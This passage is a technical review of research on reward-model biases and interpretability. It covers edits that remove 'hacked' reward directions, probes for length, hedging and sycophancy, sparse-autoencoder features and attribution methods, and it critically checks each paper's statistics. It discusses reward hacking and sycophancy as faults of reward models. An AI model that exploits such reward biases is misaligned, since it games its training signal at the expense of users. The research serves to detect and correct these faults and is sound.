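1. Find the three or four kinds of fault on which the model does worst in the training pairs.
2. For each kind, keep only the pairs in which the model scores the hacked response higher. Average the difference between the two final vectors, h_hacked − h_sound, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction v for that kind of fault.
3. Combine the directions into a projection matrix P, which keeps the part of a vector that lies in the space they span and discards the rest.
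4. Replace the reward direction with w_new = w − αPw, choosing the strength α separately for each model.

Each direction comes from only 3 to 20 pairs, 9 on average. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model preferred the better response, before and after the edit.

| Reward model | α | Targeted faults | Other faults | RM-Bench, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 Qwen3, 0.6B | 1.25 | 53.2 → 85.5 | 73.1 → 77.5 | 56.9 → 62.0 |
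| InternLM2, 1.8B | 1.10 | 58.9 → 78.9 | 74.2 → 75.4 | 59.6 → 59.5 |
| GRM Llama 3.2, 3B | 1.25 | 46.5 → 82.9 | 84.8 → 84.4 | 53.0 → 56.6 |
| Skywork V2 Llama 3.2, 3B | 1.25 | 75.1 → 92.4 | 85.5 → 86.5 | 69.4 → 70.9 |
| RM-Mistral, 7B | 2.50 | 67.9 → 90.3 | 72.3 → 76.5 | 44.4 → 65.1 |
| FsfairX, 8B | 1.75 | 57.5 → 87.0 | 75.7 → 76.6 | 50.5 → 54.4 |
| Skywork Llama 3.1, 8B | 1.10 | 65.9 → 84.4 | 91.2 → 89.6 | 54.7 → 61.2 |
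| InternLM2, 20B | 1.60 | 73.2 → 88.4 | 82.8 → 80.9 | 62.7 → 63.8 |

Liu and colleagues report an average gain of 21.1 points on the targeted faults and 2.4 points on RM-Bench, but their per-model figures average 24.0 and 5.3, and they do not explain the difference. Performance on the other faults fell for three of the eight models, by 0.4 to 1.9 points, although they write that it improved for all eight.

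Some losses within RM-Bench were larger. GRM's accuracy on maths pairs fell from 36.2% to 28.9%, and the smallest Skywork model's accuracy on code fell from 44.2% to 37.1%. The 1.8-billion-parameter InternLM2 lost 4.4 points on chat and 5.5 on safe requests that should be answered. Liu and colleagues chose α by balancing the targeted faults against RM-Bench, so the RM-Bench figures are not a fully independent test.

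### Deleting a preference and reversing it

The value of α determines what the edit does. Applying P to the new reward direction gives

P w_new = Pw − αPw = (1 − α) Pw

When α = 1, the hacked directions no longer affect the edited model's reward. When α is below 1, the model still rewards them, but less than before, and when α is above 1, it penalises them. All eight chosen values are above 1. At α = 1.10, the penalty is a tenth as strong as the original reward, and at 2.50, the value chosen for RM-Mistral, it is one and a half times as strong.

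Reversing a preference can correct errors that the preference only partly caused. Suppose a hacked response leads by 3 points, 2 along v and 1 for unrelated reasons. Deleting v leaves it 1 point ahead, so the model is still wrong. With α = 1.75, the edit subtracts 3.5 points and the sound response wins by 0.5. The benchmark counts the pair as repaired, although the unrelated cause remains. Improved accuracy after a reversal therefore shows that v distinguishes hacked responses from sound ones, but not that the model's preference for v caused its mistakes.

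In a separate ablation, Liu and colleagues removed the full directions and gained 16.67 points on the targeted faults. They do not give the strength for that test, but if "removing" means α = 1, deletion accounts for roughly 70% of the 24-point gain and reversal for the rest. A more favourable explanation for the high values of α is that they may compensate for error in the estimated directions. Directions estimated from a handful of pairs are inexact, so deleting them removes too little of the true direction. If w pointed exactly along the true direction and the estimate had a cosine similarity of 0.8 with it, an α of 1/0.8², or 1.56, would delete the true direction completely. Nobody has measured how accurate the estimates are.

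When Liu and colleagues estimated directions from all training pairs, the average cosine similarity with w was −0.05. It rose to 0.24 when they used only the pairs in which the hacked response scored higher, and they took this as a sign that those pairs better isolate what the model rewards. But w·(h_hacked − h_sound) is positive for every such pair, so the average of these differences must have a positive similarity to w, even if they have nothing else in common. Better evidence for a shared structure is that directions from the training pairs improve accuracy on new pairs.

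Liu and colleagues also split each hacked direction into a style part, estimated by contrasting long and short good responses, and a remainder. Removing the style part lowered accuracy on the targeted faults by 0.81 points and removing the remainder raised it by 5.32, while removing the whole direction raised it by 16.67. They conclude that hacking arises from directions that interact. However, directions cannot interact at the output layer, because the score is a sum over them. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so two changes that are each too small to flip a pair can flip it together. Removing a direction from w is also a different operation from removing its two perpendicular parts. Either of these could produce the result without any interaction inside the network.

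### What an edit at the output can locate

Since P is symmetric, editing the reward direction has the same effect on the score as editing the final vector:

(w − αPw)·h = w·(h − αPh)

HARVE leaves h unchanged and changes only how the output layer computes the score from it. As with the vectors that Nadaf added after the final layer, the effect on the score can be calculated directly from w, P and h. The edit can show that w has a component along a direction and that h's component along that direction varies with some property of the responses. Because h is the sum of the outputs of all layers, the edit cannot show which layer produced that component. Tracing the cause further back would require patching or ablating earlier components and checking that the final vector's component along v changes.

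A later paper by some of the same researchers shows that even the choice of direction is less obvious than it seems. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, trained an encoder, similar to a sparse autoencoder, so that particular entries of its output follow named attributes such as length or confidence. They then compared two directions to remove from w. One was the attribute's decoder vector, which is what the attribute contributes when the decoder rebuilds the activation. The other was the covariance

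C = Cov(h, z)

between the final vector h and the attribute's entry z over many responses. Averaged over five reward models, removing decoder vectors improved accuracy on three bias benchmarks by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 points. Removing covariance directions improved it by 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0.

The algebra explains part of the difference. The covariance between the score and the attribute is w·C, so deleting C from w makes that covariance zero on the data used to estimate C. Deleting the decoder vector doesn't guarantee this. But C also includes every property that tends to accompany the attribute. If long responses are also more confident and more detailed, the "length" direction includes some confidence and detail. The edit that works better is therefore less specific, and its success is weak evidence that the named attribute was the cause.

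### Length, uncertainty and position

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) also edited the final vector, but they found directions differently. As Nadaf did for concepts, they averaged the difference between the final vectors of texts that differ in one property. They then removed this direction, which they call a probe, with the projection that Mukherjee and Sitaram used on length in judges. By the identity above, this is the same operation as HARVE with a single direction, and α was 1 in all experiments except one on calibration. Fein and colleagues call the method "mechanistic reward shaping", by which they mean that they find a direction, remove it and measure the change in the score, without claiming to explain a circuit.

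They tested five reward models: three from Skywork's second generation, one from the Allen Institute for AI and an older one from OpenAssistant built on the text model DeBERTa. To test for length bias, they paired an incorrect answer to a school maths problem with a correct answer of about the same length, and then with a wordy version of the correct answer nearly three times as long. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the model scored the correct answer higher, before and after the edit.

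| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Wordy correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |
| Skywork Qwen, 0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 |
| Skywork Qwen, 8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
| AllenAI Llama, 8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |
| Skywork Llama, 8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |

DeBERTa picked out wordy correct answers only because it rewarded length. With the length direction removed, its accuracy is close to chance on both versions. The other four models penalise wordiness, which Fein and colleagues attribute to training data curated against length bias. Removing the length direction closes most of the gap between the two versions for three of these models, but for Skywork Llama it only shrinks the gap from 7.5 points to 5.5.

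On RewardBench 2, the same probes cut DeBERTa's correlation between score and length from 0.611 to 0.067, as intended. In the other four models the correlation was already positive (0.267 to 0.465) and, surprisingly, rose slightly after the edit. Fein and colleagues read the rise as a correction of the penalty on long responses. It also means that these models score longer responses higher across a broad benchmark while penalising padded solutions to maths problems. They have no single length bias that one direction could represent, and the probe captures the kind that its examples contrast. Fein and colleagues therefore built new probes from AlpacaEval responses for an open-ended test on AlpacaEval.

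The results on uncertainty are the most convincing. The probe contrasts "The answer is…" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…". Before the edit, adding the hedge to a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy in ranking it above a plain incorrect answer by 22.6 points on average. After the edit, the drop was between −3.6 and 1.8 points. On MMLU, a benchmark of academic questions, Skywork Llama had preferred the direct wording of a correct answer to the hedged wording on 99.7% of the questions it ranked correctly and 98.6% of those it got wrong. After the edit, the figures were 65.4% and 33.7%. The model's scores therefore contained some information about its own reliability, which the penalty on hedging had hidden. Mukherjee and Sitaram found no comparable benefit from removing length directions from judges.

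The calibration experiment measured how well a model's preference among the labels "low", "medium" and "high" confidence correlated with the correctness of its choice. The result depended on the strength of the edit, α. For the larger Skywork Qwen model, the correlation rose from 0.182 to 0.386 at α = 1 but fell to 0.008 at α = 1.5. No model had a correlation above 0.06 at α = 1.5. A preference for stated confidence is partly justified, and reversing it removed the useful part.

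Editing reduced position bias in DeBERTa but not in the Skywork Llama model. As the correct answer moved among options A to D, the standard deviation of accuracy on maths questions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points for DeBERTa but stayed at about 7.6 for Skywork Llama. Across all five models, the edits lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to no less than 69.3%. Fein and colleagues call this non-inferior, but their 5-point margin would also allow a moderate loss.

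### Agreement with the user and a model's style

Fein and colleagues call length, uncertainty and position "low-complexity" biases, and contrast them with "high-complexity" biases that a linear edit does not fix. One high-complexity bias is sycophancy, here the tendency to prefer a response that agrees with an answer the user suggested. On questions where the reward models ranked the responses correctly without a suggestion, they still preferred the response that agreed with a wrong suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases.

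The sycophancy probe contrasts agreeing with a suggestion and disagreeing with it. Removing what the probe detects often reduced agreement with wrong suggestions, but also with correct ones. On a collection of reasoning tasks, the larger Skywork Qwen model's rate of giving in to wrong suggestions fell from 36.5% to 16.0%, while its rate of accepting helpful corrections fell from 57.0% to 16.8%. On maths questions, the edit made the AllenAI model give in to wrong suggestions more often, from 75.6% to 88.7%, and accept helpful corrections less often, from 96.3% to 27.6%.

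In the Skywork example, the edit made the model less responsive to agreement, as the arithmetic predicts. But no separate direction distinguishes agreeing with a user who is right from agreeing with one who is wrong. If a reward model cannot tell which user is right, nothing in its final vector separates the two cases. The edit's failure therefore does not show that agreement itself is spread over many parts of the network or represented in a complicated way.

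The other resistant bias is sensitivity to a model's style. Fein and colleagues measured how likely a response is under one language model compared with the median of nine others, and correlated this with the reward score over 4,800 responses. The average size of the correlation was only 0.08 to 0.12, but individual values reached 0.37. They interpret this as reward models favouring familiar phrasing. But all five reward models had positive correlations with the same language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (0.18 to 0.37), which would also happen if responses typical of that model were better. No intervention in the experiment could separate the two explanations, and they give no result for removing a style direction from the score.

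They do test their grouping separately. They train a classifier to distinguish two kinds of text by their final vectors, remove the direction it used, and train another classifier. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. The table gives the range of scores across the five reward models.

| Property | First classifier | After removing its direction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
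| Uncertainty | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Position | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Model style | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |
| Agreement with wrong or right suggestions | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |

The results for length and uncertainty are what we would expect from a single direction, except for length in the smallest Skywork model. The agreement row fits the explanation above, since the first classifier could barely separate the two kinds. Style, however, looks much like position. In four of the five models, removing one direction brought the style classifier down to 0.54 or less, so this test gives little reason to put style and position in different groups.

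The grouping shows which biases a simple edit can reduce, but it gives less evidence about where they arise. If removing one direction from the final vector removes a bias, the bias could come from a single attention head or from a hundred components that all write along that direction. An edit may also fail to reduce a bias because a useful signal shares the direction, because the property lies along several directions, or because the examples used to build the probe contrasted the wrong thing.

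### A bias that moves elsewhere

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) describe probe removal and similar edits, including their own, as associational. These edits remove the statistical relation between a feature and the score on a particular dataset, but they do not estimate the feature's controlled direct effect on the true reward, which preference data alone cannot identify. CIRM does calculate a controlled direct effect, but it holds neurons fixed instead of a feature of the text, and those neurons are linked to length only by a correlation.

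They also prove that no score computed on a fixed benchmark can distinguish a bias that an edit has removed from one that it has moved to another feature or overcorrected, even if the benchmark includes the true reward of every response. The reason is that the benchmark contains no information about the policy that will train on the edited scores. In their simplest setting, the policy's features start with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, the reward is c·φ for a vector of features φ, and β sets how strongly training holds the policy to its starting point. After training, the average features are

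Σc / β

Setting the reward for length, c_length, to zero changes the average confidence by −Σ_cl · c_length / β, where Σ_cl is the covariance between confidence and length in the policy's own responses. If c_length and β are 1 and the covariance is −0.5, removing the length reward raises average confidence by 0.5. If the covariance is 0, average confidence stays the same. The benchmark results are identical in both cases.

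To test this in practice, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the scores of a Skywork reward model minus a length penalty, with four random seeds per setting. As the penalty increased, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes.

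The downstream results for BiasReducer are more favourable. Training on the original Mistral reward model lengthened a policy's responses from 274 to 331 words, while training on the edited model lengthened them only to 285. Claude Sonnet 5 also rated the responses from the second policy higher for quality (4.53 against 4.29 out of 10). Only the output layer differed between the two reward models, so the edited component of w caused part of the extra length. Liu and colleagues also report less sycophancy, but their main results do not include stated confidence or factual accuracy, which both got worse under Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty.

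## Sparse features as explanations of reward

The edits in the previous section used directions computed from averages, which mix properties that tend to occur together. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks an activation into finer parts, rewriting it as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers hope that each feature represents one recognisable property of the text, so that they can explain a reward model's score by listing a few properties and how much each contributed.

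Such an explanation makes three claims, and each needs its own test:

- The feature goes with preference, meaning that it is more active on the responses people prefer.
- Changing the feature changes the score.
- The feature's label, usually a sentence written by another language model, describes what the feature responds to.

### How a score becomes a sum over features

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation h into a long list of strengths f₁, f₂, …, typically 8 to 32 times as long as h. In the common TopK version, it keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation from one direction dᵢ per feature and a constant vector c:

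ĥ = Σ fᵢ dᵢ + c

Training makes ĥ as close to h as possible. The remainder, e = h − ĥ, is the reconstruction error. Putting this into the formula for the score, r = w·h + b, gives

r = Σ fᵢ (w·dᵢ) + (w·c + b) + w·e

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, call the sum a reward scorecard. Each feature's coefficient w·dᵢ is the same for every response, and only its strength fᵢ varies. Suppose three features are active in a response, with strengths 4, 2 and 1 and coefficients 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2. They contribute 2.0, 0.6 and −0.2 points. With a constant of −0.4, the total is 2.0. If the model's own score is 2.3, the remaining 0.3 is the error term.

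At the last layer, the formula is exact once it includes the error term. A small error can still matter, because the score depends on a single direction. Take an activation of length 100 with 4,096 entries, a w of length 1, and a reconstruction that misses 1% of the squared length. The error then has length 10. If it points in a random direction, it changes the score by about 10/√4096, or 0.16. If it points along w, it changes the score by 10. Beigi and colleagues therefore add a second term to the training loss that penalises error along w:

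‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (w·h − w·ĥ)²

At an earlier layer, fᵢ (w·dᵢ) gives only the feature's direct attribution and omits its indirect effect through later layers. A better estimate of the feature's contribution is fᵢ (g·dᵢ), where g is the gradient of the score with respect to the activation at that layer. At the last layer g equals w, so the two formulas give the same result. At an earlier layer g varies between responses, so the feature's coefficient g·dᵢ is not fixed, and the estimate is reliable only for small changes to the activation.

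Beigi and colleagues applied the scorecard to a reward model reconstructed from behaviour. They trained a network to pick out an RLHF-trained policy's response from among responses the same model gave before RLHF, and treated the network's score as the reward that RLHF had optimised. In tests with five known reward models, the reconstruction ranked 84% to 88% of pairs the same way as the original. Two networks can agree that often and still use different features, so the scorecard explains the reconstruction but is only suggestive evidence about the original.

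### An early test on a 7-billion-parameter model

A 2024 experiment used sparse features to find oddities in a preference model built on GPT-J and trained on HH-RLHF. The experimenters trained autoencoders with about 32,000 features on each of six layers. They selected the 2,000 preference pairs with the widest score gaps from a set of about 155,000. They then used gradients to shortlist 300 features and removed these one at a time to measure the actual change in score.

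Many of the features were superficial. The model penalised web addresses and the phrase "I don't know", and it rewarded "Thank you. No problem!" even when it was irrelevant to the question. Removing the "I don't know" feature from one response raised its score from 4.79 to 6.02. The competing response's score did not change, since the feature was inactive there. The experimenters also wrote new responses with and without each property and checked that the score moved as expected from the feature's label. They therefore tested all three claims, though only on a few prompts.

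The features explained only part of the score differences. Removing two features for repeated text closed most of the score gap between repetitive and ordinary answers. Removing the five strongest web address features did not close the gap for web addresses. Removing three features for "you're right" and "I stand corrected" lowered the inflated scores, but not to normal. Other features or the reconstruction error must have accounted for the rest.

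### Ranking safety features by contrast

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for the features that a reward model uses to judge safety. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 preference pairs, most of them about safety, and then trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on activations three quarters of the way through the network. They read the features only at the last token of each sentence, where information about the whole sentence tends to collect.

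For each feature, let A⁺ be its total activation over all preferred responses and A⁻ its total over all rejected ones. Its contrast score is

s = (A⁺ − A⁻) / (A⁺ + A⁻ + C)

where C is the average of A⁺ + A⁻ over all features and keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated the features with the largest contrast, positive or negative, for relevance to safety on a scale from 1 to 5. Shi and colleagues kept 32 features rated 5. The totals are sums over sentences, so if the preferred responses tend to be longer, many features will get a positive score for that reason alone.

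They tested the features by changing the training data. They scored each preference pair by how much more active the "safe" features were, relative to the "unsafe" ones, per token in the preferred response than in the rejected one. They then flipped the labels of the highest-scoring pairs, trained new reward models on the altered data, and compared their accuracy with that of models trained after flipping random pairs or pairs chosen by the original model's score gap. The table gives accuracy on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench after flipping 5% of the pairs.

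| Pairs flipped | 1B: safety | 1B: chat | 3B: safety | 3B: chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| Random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| Chosen by score gap | 77.7 | 57.5 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| Chosen by safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

The features identify the pairs from which the model learns safety, and flipping those pairs leaves chat accuracy intact. Flipping 0.5% of the pairs, about 500, lowered the smaller model's safety accuracy to 83.1%. Flipping pairs chosen by GPT-4o-mini's ratings had almost no effect on safety accuracy, so the features captured information that the ratings did not. Removing the lowest-scoring pairs from the training data helped less, with a best result of 94.2% for the smaller model, compared with 91.2% to 93.0% for removing random pairs.

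This is evidence about the data, because a new reward model trained on flipped labels learns different preferences whether or not the old model's score depended on those 32 features. A feature that tracked refusals but had no influence on the score would pick out the same pairs.

Shi and colleagues also tested one feature directly by multiplying its activation by 5 while the reward model scored responses. GPT-4o had linked this feature to refusing harmful requests. The change raised the scores of preferred responses by an average of 1.04 points in 20 safety pairs and 0.02 points in 20 chat pairs. The safety result shows that the feature affects the score. The chat result shows only that the feature is nearly inactive in chat, because multiplying an activation near zero has little effect. They did not amplify any other features for comparison.

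The labels are weaker. GPT-4o's scale gives a 5 to anything strongly related to safety, with "unsafe content or refusal" as the examples, so a feature for unsafe content and a feature for refusals can get the same score. The top-ranked feature has a contrast score of +0.59, so it is more active in the preferred, mostly safer responses. But GPT-4o wrote that it responds to content promoting harmful or discriminatory material. It may respond to the topic of harm, including in refusals. Another feature is listed as unsafe, although both GPT-4o and a human annotator wrote that it concerns avoiding harm. In one of its example pairs, the rejected response refuses to give tips for a video game because the game involves stabbing enemies. The feature's negative score makes sense if it responds to needless refusals, but "unsafe" is the wrong label for it.

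### A reward model built from features

In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built sparse features into the reward model itself, in a design called SARM.

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using the last token of each sentence in a large collection of web text.
2. Discard the decoder and all layers above the middle one, and attach a linear layer with a single output to the encoder.
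3. Freeze the encoder, and train the linear layer and the layers below the encoder on 80,000 preference pairs.

The score is then

r = Σ zᵢ wᵢ

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i and wᵢ its weight in the linear layer. The formula has no error term because the model never rebuilds the activation, and it omits no later computation because there are no later layers. Setting wᵢ to zero changes the score of any response by exactly −zᵢwᵢ. SARM therefore settles how features enter the score, which the other studies can only estimate.

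Interpretability did not reduce accuracy. The largest SARM, with 4.3 billion parameters, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model and 72.3 for GPT-4.1. The score depended on the layer at which the base model was cut and its features read. A smaller SARM built on a 28-layer model scored 36.2 with features from layer 7, 62.5 with layer 14 and 64.2 with layer 21.

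To show that the features allow control, Zhang and colleagues picked the feature with the highest contrast score on safety pairs and multiplied its weight by a constant. The scores of preferred responses to safety prompts rose, while the distribution of all other scores hardly moved. They show this in plots but do not report the size of the shift or the accuracy afterwards. The other scores include those of rejected responses to safety prompts and of every response to every other prompt, so a rise in the scores of unsafe responses could go unnoticed. It follows from the formula that a larger weight raises the score of a response with the feature. The small change in the other scores shows where the feature is active.

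The formula does not specify what zᵢ responds to. Suppose a language model labels a feature "ethical considerations", but the feature fires on polite closing lines. Every contribution in the sum would still be correct, but the claim that the reward model rewards ethical considerations would be false. In a similar real case, Zhang and colleagues give a feature that label and a weight of +0.0007, and one of the three sentences they print for it is an offer to answer further questions. Two other features, labelled "calculations and programming" and "general advice", share an example sentence about reusable code.

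Their control for accuracy makes the same point. They replaced the trained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, and the model still scored 68.4, more than ArmoRM's 66.5. Its reward is also a weighted sum of its units, as in SARM, but nobody would expect those units to have clear meanings. The trained encoder adds 5.2 points, which shows that its features help predict preferences, but not that they are easy to name.

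Training could also change what the features mean, because the encoder is frozen but the layers that feed it keep learning. The loss rewards only correct rankings, so it does not stop the model from making an old feature fire on something new if that improves its rankings. Zhang and colleagues wrote their labels after training, so the labels at least refer to the final model. But GPT-4o saw only texts that activated each feature, and nobody checked whether the labels predict which new texts will activate the features. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that autoencoder training does not guarantee features that match human concepts.

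### Switching off formatting features

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce format bias in existing reward models without changing their weights. Format bias is the tendency to score a response higher for its headings, lists and bold type. All six models they used descend from Llama 3.1 8B, so the team could use public autoencoders for that model, which have 131,072 features per layer. Three of the six are more closely related, since two of them build on Skywork reward models.

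GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 answers in Markdown, a simple markup language for formatting text, and a plain version of each with the same words. For each feature, Sun and colleagues computed the average difference in activation between the two versions (strength) and how much that difference varied across pairs (instability). They scaled both to run from 0 to 1 and ranked features by

strength / (instability + ε)

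where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They selected the top ten features across layers 0 to 9. While the reward model scored a response, they set these features to zero and replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, except at special tokens such as the end marker. Because the model usually reads its score at that marker, the edit can reach the score only through later attention layers, and w·dᵢ says nothing about its effect.

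They tested the edit on RM-Bench, where the better response is more elaborate in style than the worse one in easy pairs, equally elaborate in normal pairs, and less elaborate in hard pairs. The table gives accuracy before and after the edit. The last column gives overall accuracy under their control, which subtracts the average difference between Markdown and plain activations at each layer.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall | Overall, control |
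|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 88.9 → 83.9 | 74.9 → 74.1 | 47.3 → 56.5 | 70.3 → 71.5 | 52.1 |
| QRM | 87.8 → 81.1 | 73.4 → 71.2 | 47.5 → 54.9 | 69.5 → 69.1 | 47.6 |
| URM | 83.9 → 78.3 | 73.7 → 73.0 | 53.7 → 61.0 | 70.5 → 70.8 | 51.8 |
| AllenAI, base Llama | 85.5 → 81.3 | 73.3 → 71.8 | 51.0 → 54.4 | 69.9 → 69.2 | 49.2 |
| AllenAI, instruct Llama | 90.7 → 87.1 | 75.8 → 75.1 | 43.8 → 50.1 | 70.1 → 70.8 | 59.5 |
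| Tulu 3 | 91.9 → 86.4 | 73.8 → 73.6 | 33.9 → 44.2 | 66.5 → 68.1 | 49.0 |

The edit weakens the influence of style. Accuracy on hard pairs rose from 53.7% to 61.0% for URM and from 47.3% to 56.5% for Skywork, while accuracy on normal pairs fell by only 1 point on average. General damage to the models would have pushed every figure towards 50%. The edit removes only part of the influence, since the average gap between easy and hard pairs shrank from about 42 points to 29. Length may account for some of the remaining gap, because elaborate responses are often longer.

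Switching off the ten features this way also discards the reconstruction error, because the activation is replaced with its reconstruction. Sun and colleagues found that reconstruction alone, with no feature switched off, changed a reward model's score by an average of 0.65 to 1.14 points in layers 0 to 9. That is not negligible beside the average lead of 6.4 points that Nadaf found for Skywork on helpfulness pairs. Sun and colleagues don't report RM-Bench accuracy for reconstruction alone or for switching off ten other features. Subtracting only the selected features from the activation, h − Σ fᵢdᵢ, would preserve the reconstruction error.

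Sun and colleagues' control is weak. At each successive layer, it subtracts one vector from every response, formatted or not. Each layer's vector already contains most of the vectors from earlier layers, so the repeated subtractions remove several times the intended amount. On Skywork, the control lowered accuracy on easy pairs to 20.8% and raised it on hard pairs to 81.5%, as a strong new preference for plain text would. Fein and colleagues instead removed average directions from the final vector, once and by projection, and lost less than a point of accuracy on RewardBench 2. Their result casts doubt on Sun and colleagues' conclusion that effective debiasing requires sparse features.

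Most of the 100 highest-ranked features are in layers 1 to 3, so Sun and colleagues infer that reward models encode format bias in their early layers. They searched only layers 0 to 9, because the public autoencoders reconstruct later layers of reward models badly. As with the length neurons that Shinoda and colleagues found in early layers, the result shows where formatting can be detected but not where the preference for it arises.

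Other results suggest that a large activation difference does not reliably indicate a large effect on the score. When Sun and colleagues chose features from 100 answer pairs instead of 500, six of the ten were the same, but the gain on Skywork's hard pairs fell from 9.2 points to 1.4. The features that differed must therefore account for much of the gain. When they switched off Skywork's ten features in Tulu 3, accuracy on hard pairs rose by 28.4 points, almost three times the gain from Tulu 3's own ten. Accuracy on normal pairs fell from 73.8% to 63.4%, so these features also carry information that Tulu 3 uses to judge content.

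The labels came from GPT-4o-mini through Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, and several are wrong about what the features detect. One feature is labelled "terms related to software installation and usage instructions", but its strongest examples contain Markdown headings and code blocks. Another has a label about Python data structures but fires on bold and italic markers. A third fires on any double asterisk, including ones that are not formatting. Sun and colleagues found these features by comparing texts that differ only in markup, which gave them good evidence of what the features respond to without the labels. Someone searching the catalogue for "formatting" could have missed most of them.

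### Do importance scores predict the effect of an edit?

All of these selection rules except the gradient shortlist of 2024 rank features by how they behave on ordinary text. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, October 2026) proves that such scores cannot in general determine what an intervention will do. In its simplest example, two numbers in an activation are always equal on ordinary text, and the output depends only on the second. A regression on the first number predicts that raising it by 1 raises the output by 1, but raising it alone does nothing. More ordinary text would not reveal the error, because the two numbers never differ there.

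The gradient can. For an edit that adds Δ to the activation h, they define the edit's attribution as

α = average of Δ · ∇F(h)

where F is the model's output. For removing a feature at one token, Δ is −fᵢdᵢ, so this is the estimate fᵢ (g·dᵢ) with its sign reversed. One backward pass through the network gives it for every feature at once.

Guo and colleagues tested both kinds of score in four language models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B, on tasks such as naming a country's language. For small steering steps, the attribution matched the measured effect almost perfectly, with a median ratio of 1.00 in every model, while regression coefficients overstated it by a factor of more than 100. When the step equaled a feature's highest natural activation, the attribution still had the right sign for nearly all features, but at five times that size it was off by more than half for most of them.

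When they removed single features, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases and the regression in 17% to 35%. The regression scores below 50% because they count a prediction of no change as wrong, and many features never fire at the final token, the only position the regression reads. They also checked which score ranked the feature with the largest steering effect first. The attribution did so in 16 of 28 comparisons, a statistical importance test in 3 and the regression coefficient in 1. In most comparisons, sets of features chosen by attribution also had larger effects than sets chosen by average activation differences, the kind of evidence that SAFER and SteerRM rely on.

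*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) reports less encouraging results. Xie and Al-Moubayed used GPT-2 Small to classify the sentiment of film reviews and compared three ways of assigning importance to features: SHAP, which divides a prediction among its inputs, and two gradient methods. The methods agreed with one another, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80, but their scores correlated at only 0.20 to 0.28 with the measured size of steering effects and near zero with the direction of those effects.

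The two papers are compatible because they take gradients of different things. Guo and colleagues differentiate the output of the language model that they then edit. Xie and Al-Moubayed compute importance for a separate classifier trained on the features, then measure how steering changes the language model's preference between "wonderful" and "awful". The classifier may rely on features that the language model does not use. The first approach applies directly to a reward model, whose score is a single number with a gradient, but neither paper tested one.

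A measured effect of zero can also come from an error in the experiment. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a case in small models with known features. The software matched learned features to the known ones by the absolute value of their similarity, so it accepted a feature that pointed the opposite way and steered it in the wrong direction. The model's output function cut off the resulting negative values, so the measured effect was exactly 0.

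Xie and Al-Moubayed made controlled edits to the sentiment of sentences and tested whether importance scores picked out the features that had changed. When they added a sentiment clause, the scores ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one 79% of the time. When they deleted the only sentiment word in a sentence, this fell to 52%, close to guessing. A sum over active features similarly misses the effect of absent content. If a response scores badly because it lacks a warning, the feature for warnings has strength 0 and adds nothing to the sum, so the missing points appear only in a comparison with a response that has a warning.

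## Circuits inside language models used as judges

A circuit includes the connections between a network's components, which a list of neurons or features leaves out, so it can in principle show how the network turns a response into a score. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, traced circuits in five open models used as judges: Gemma 3 (12 and 27 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (7 and 14 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion).

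They wanted to explain why a judge's opinion changes with the answer format. The smaller Gemma model rated the similarity of two sentences about a boy jumping into a lake at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether the sentences were similar. The judges rated one text at a time from 1 to 5 on five tasks: the grammar of a sentence, whether one sentence follows from another, the similarity of two sentences, the sentiment of Yelp reviews, and the helpfulness of responses from RewardBench. In place of a reward model's score, they used the expected rating

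EV = Σ r · P(r)

where P(r) is the probability that the judge gives to rating r. A judge that gives 60% to a 4 and 40% to a 5 has an expected rating of 4.4.

### Estimating a million connections at once

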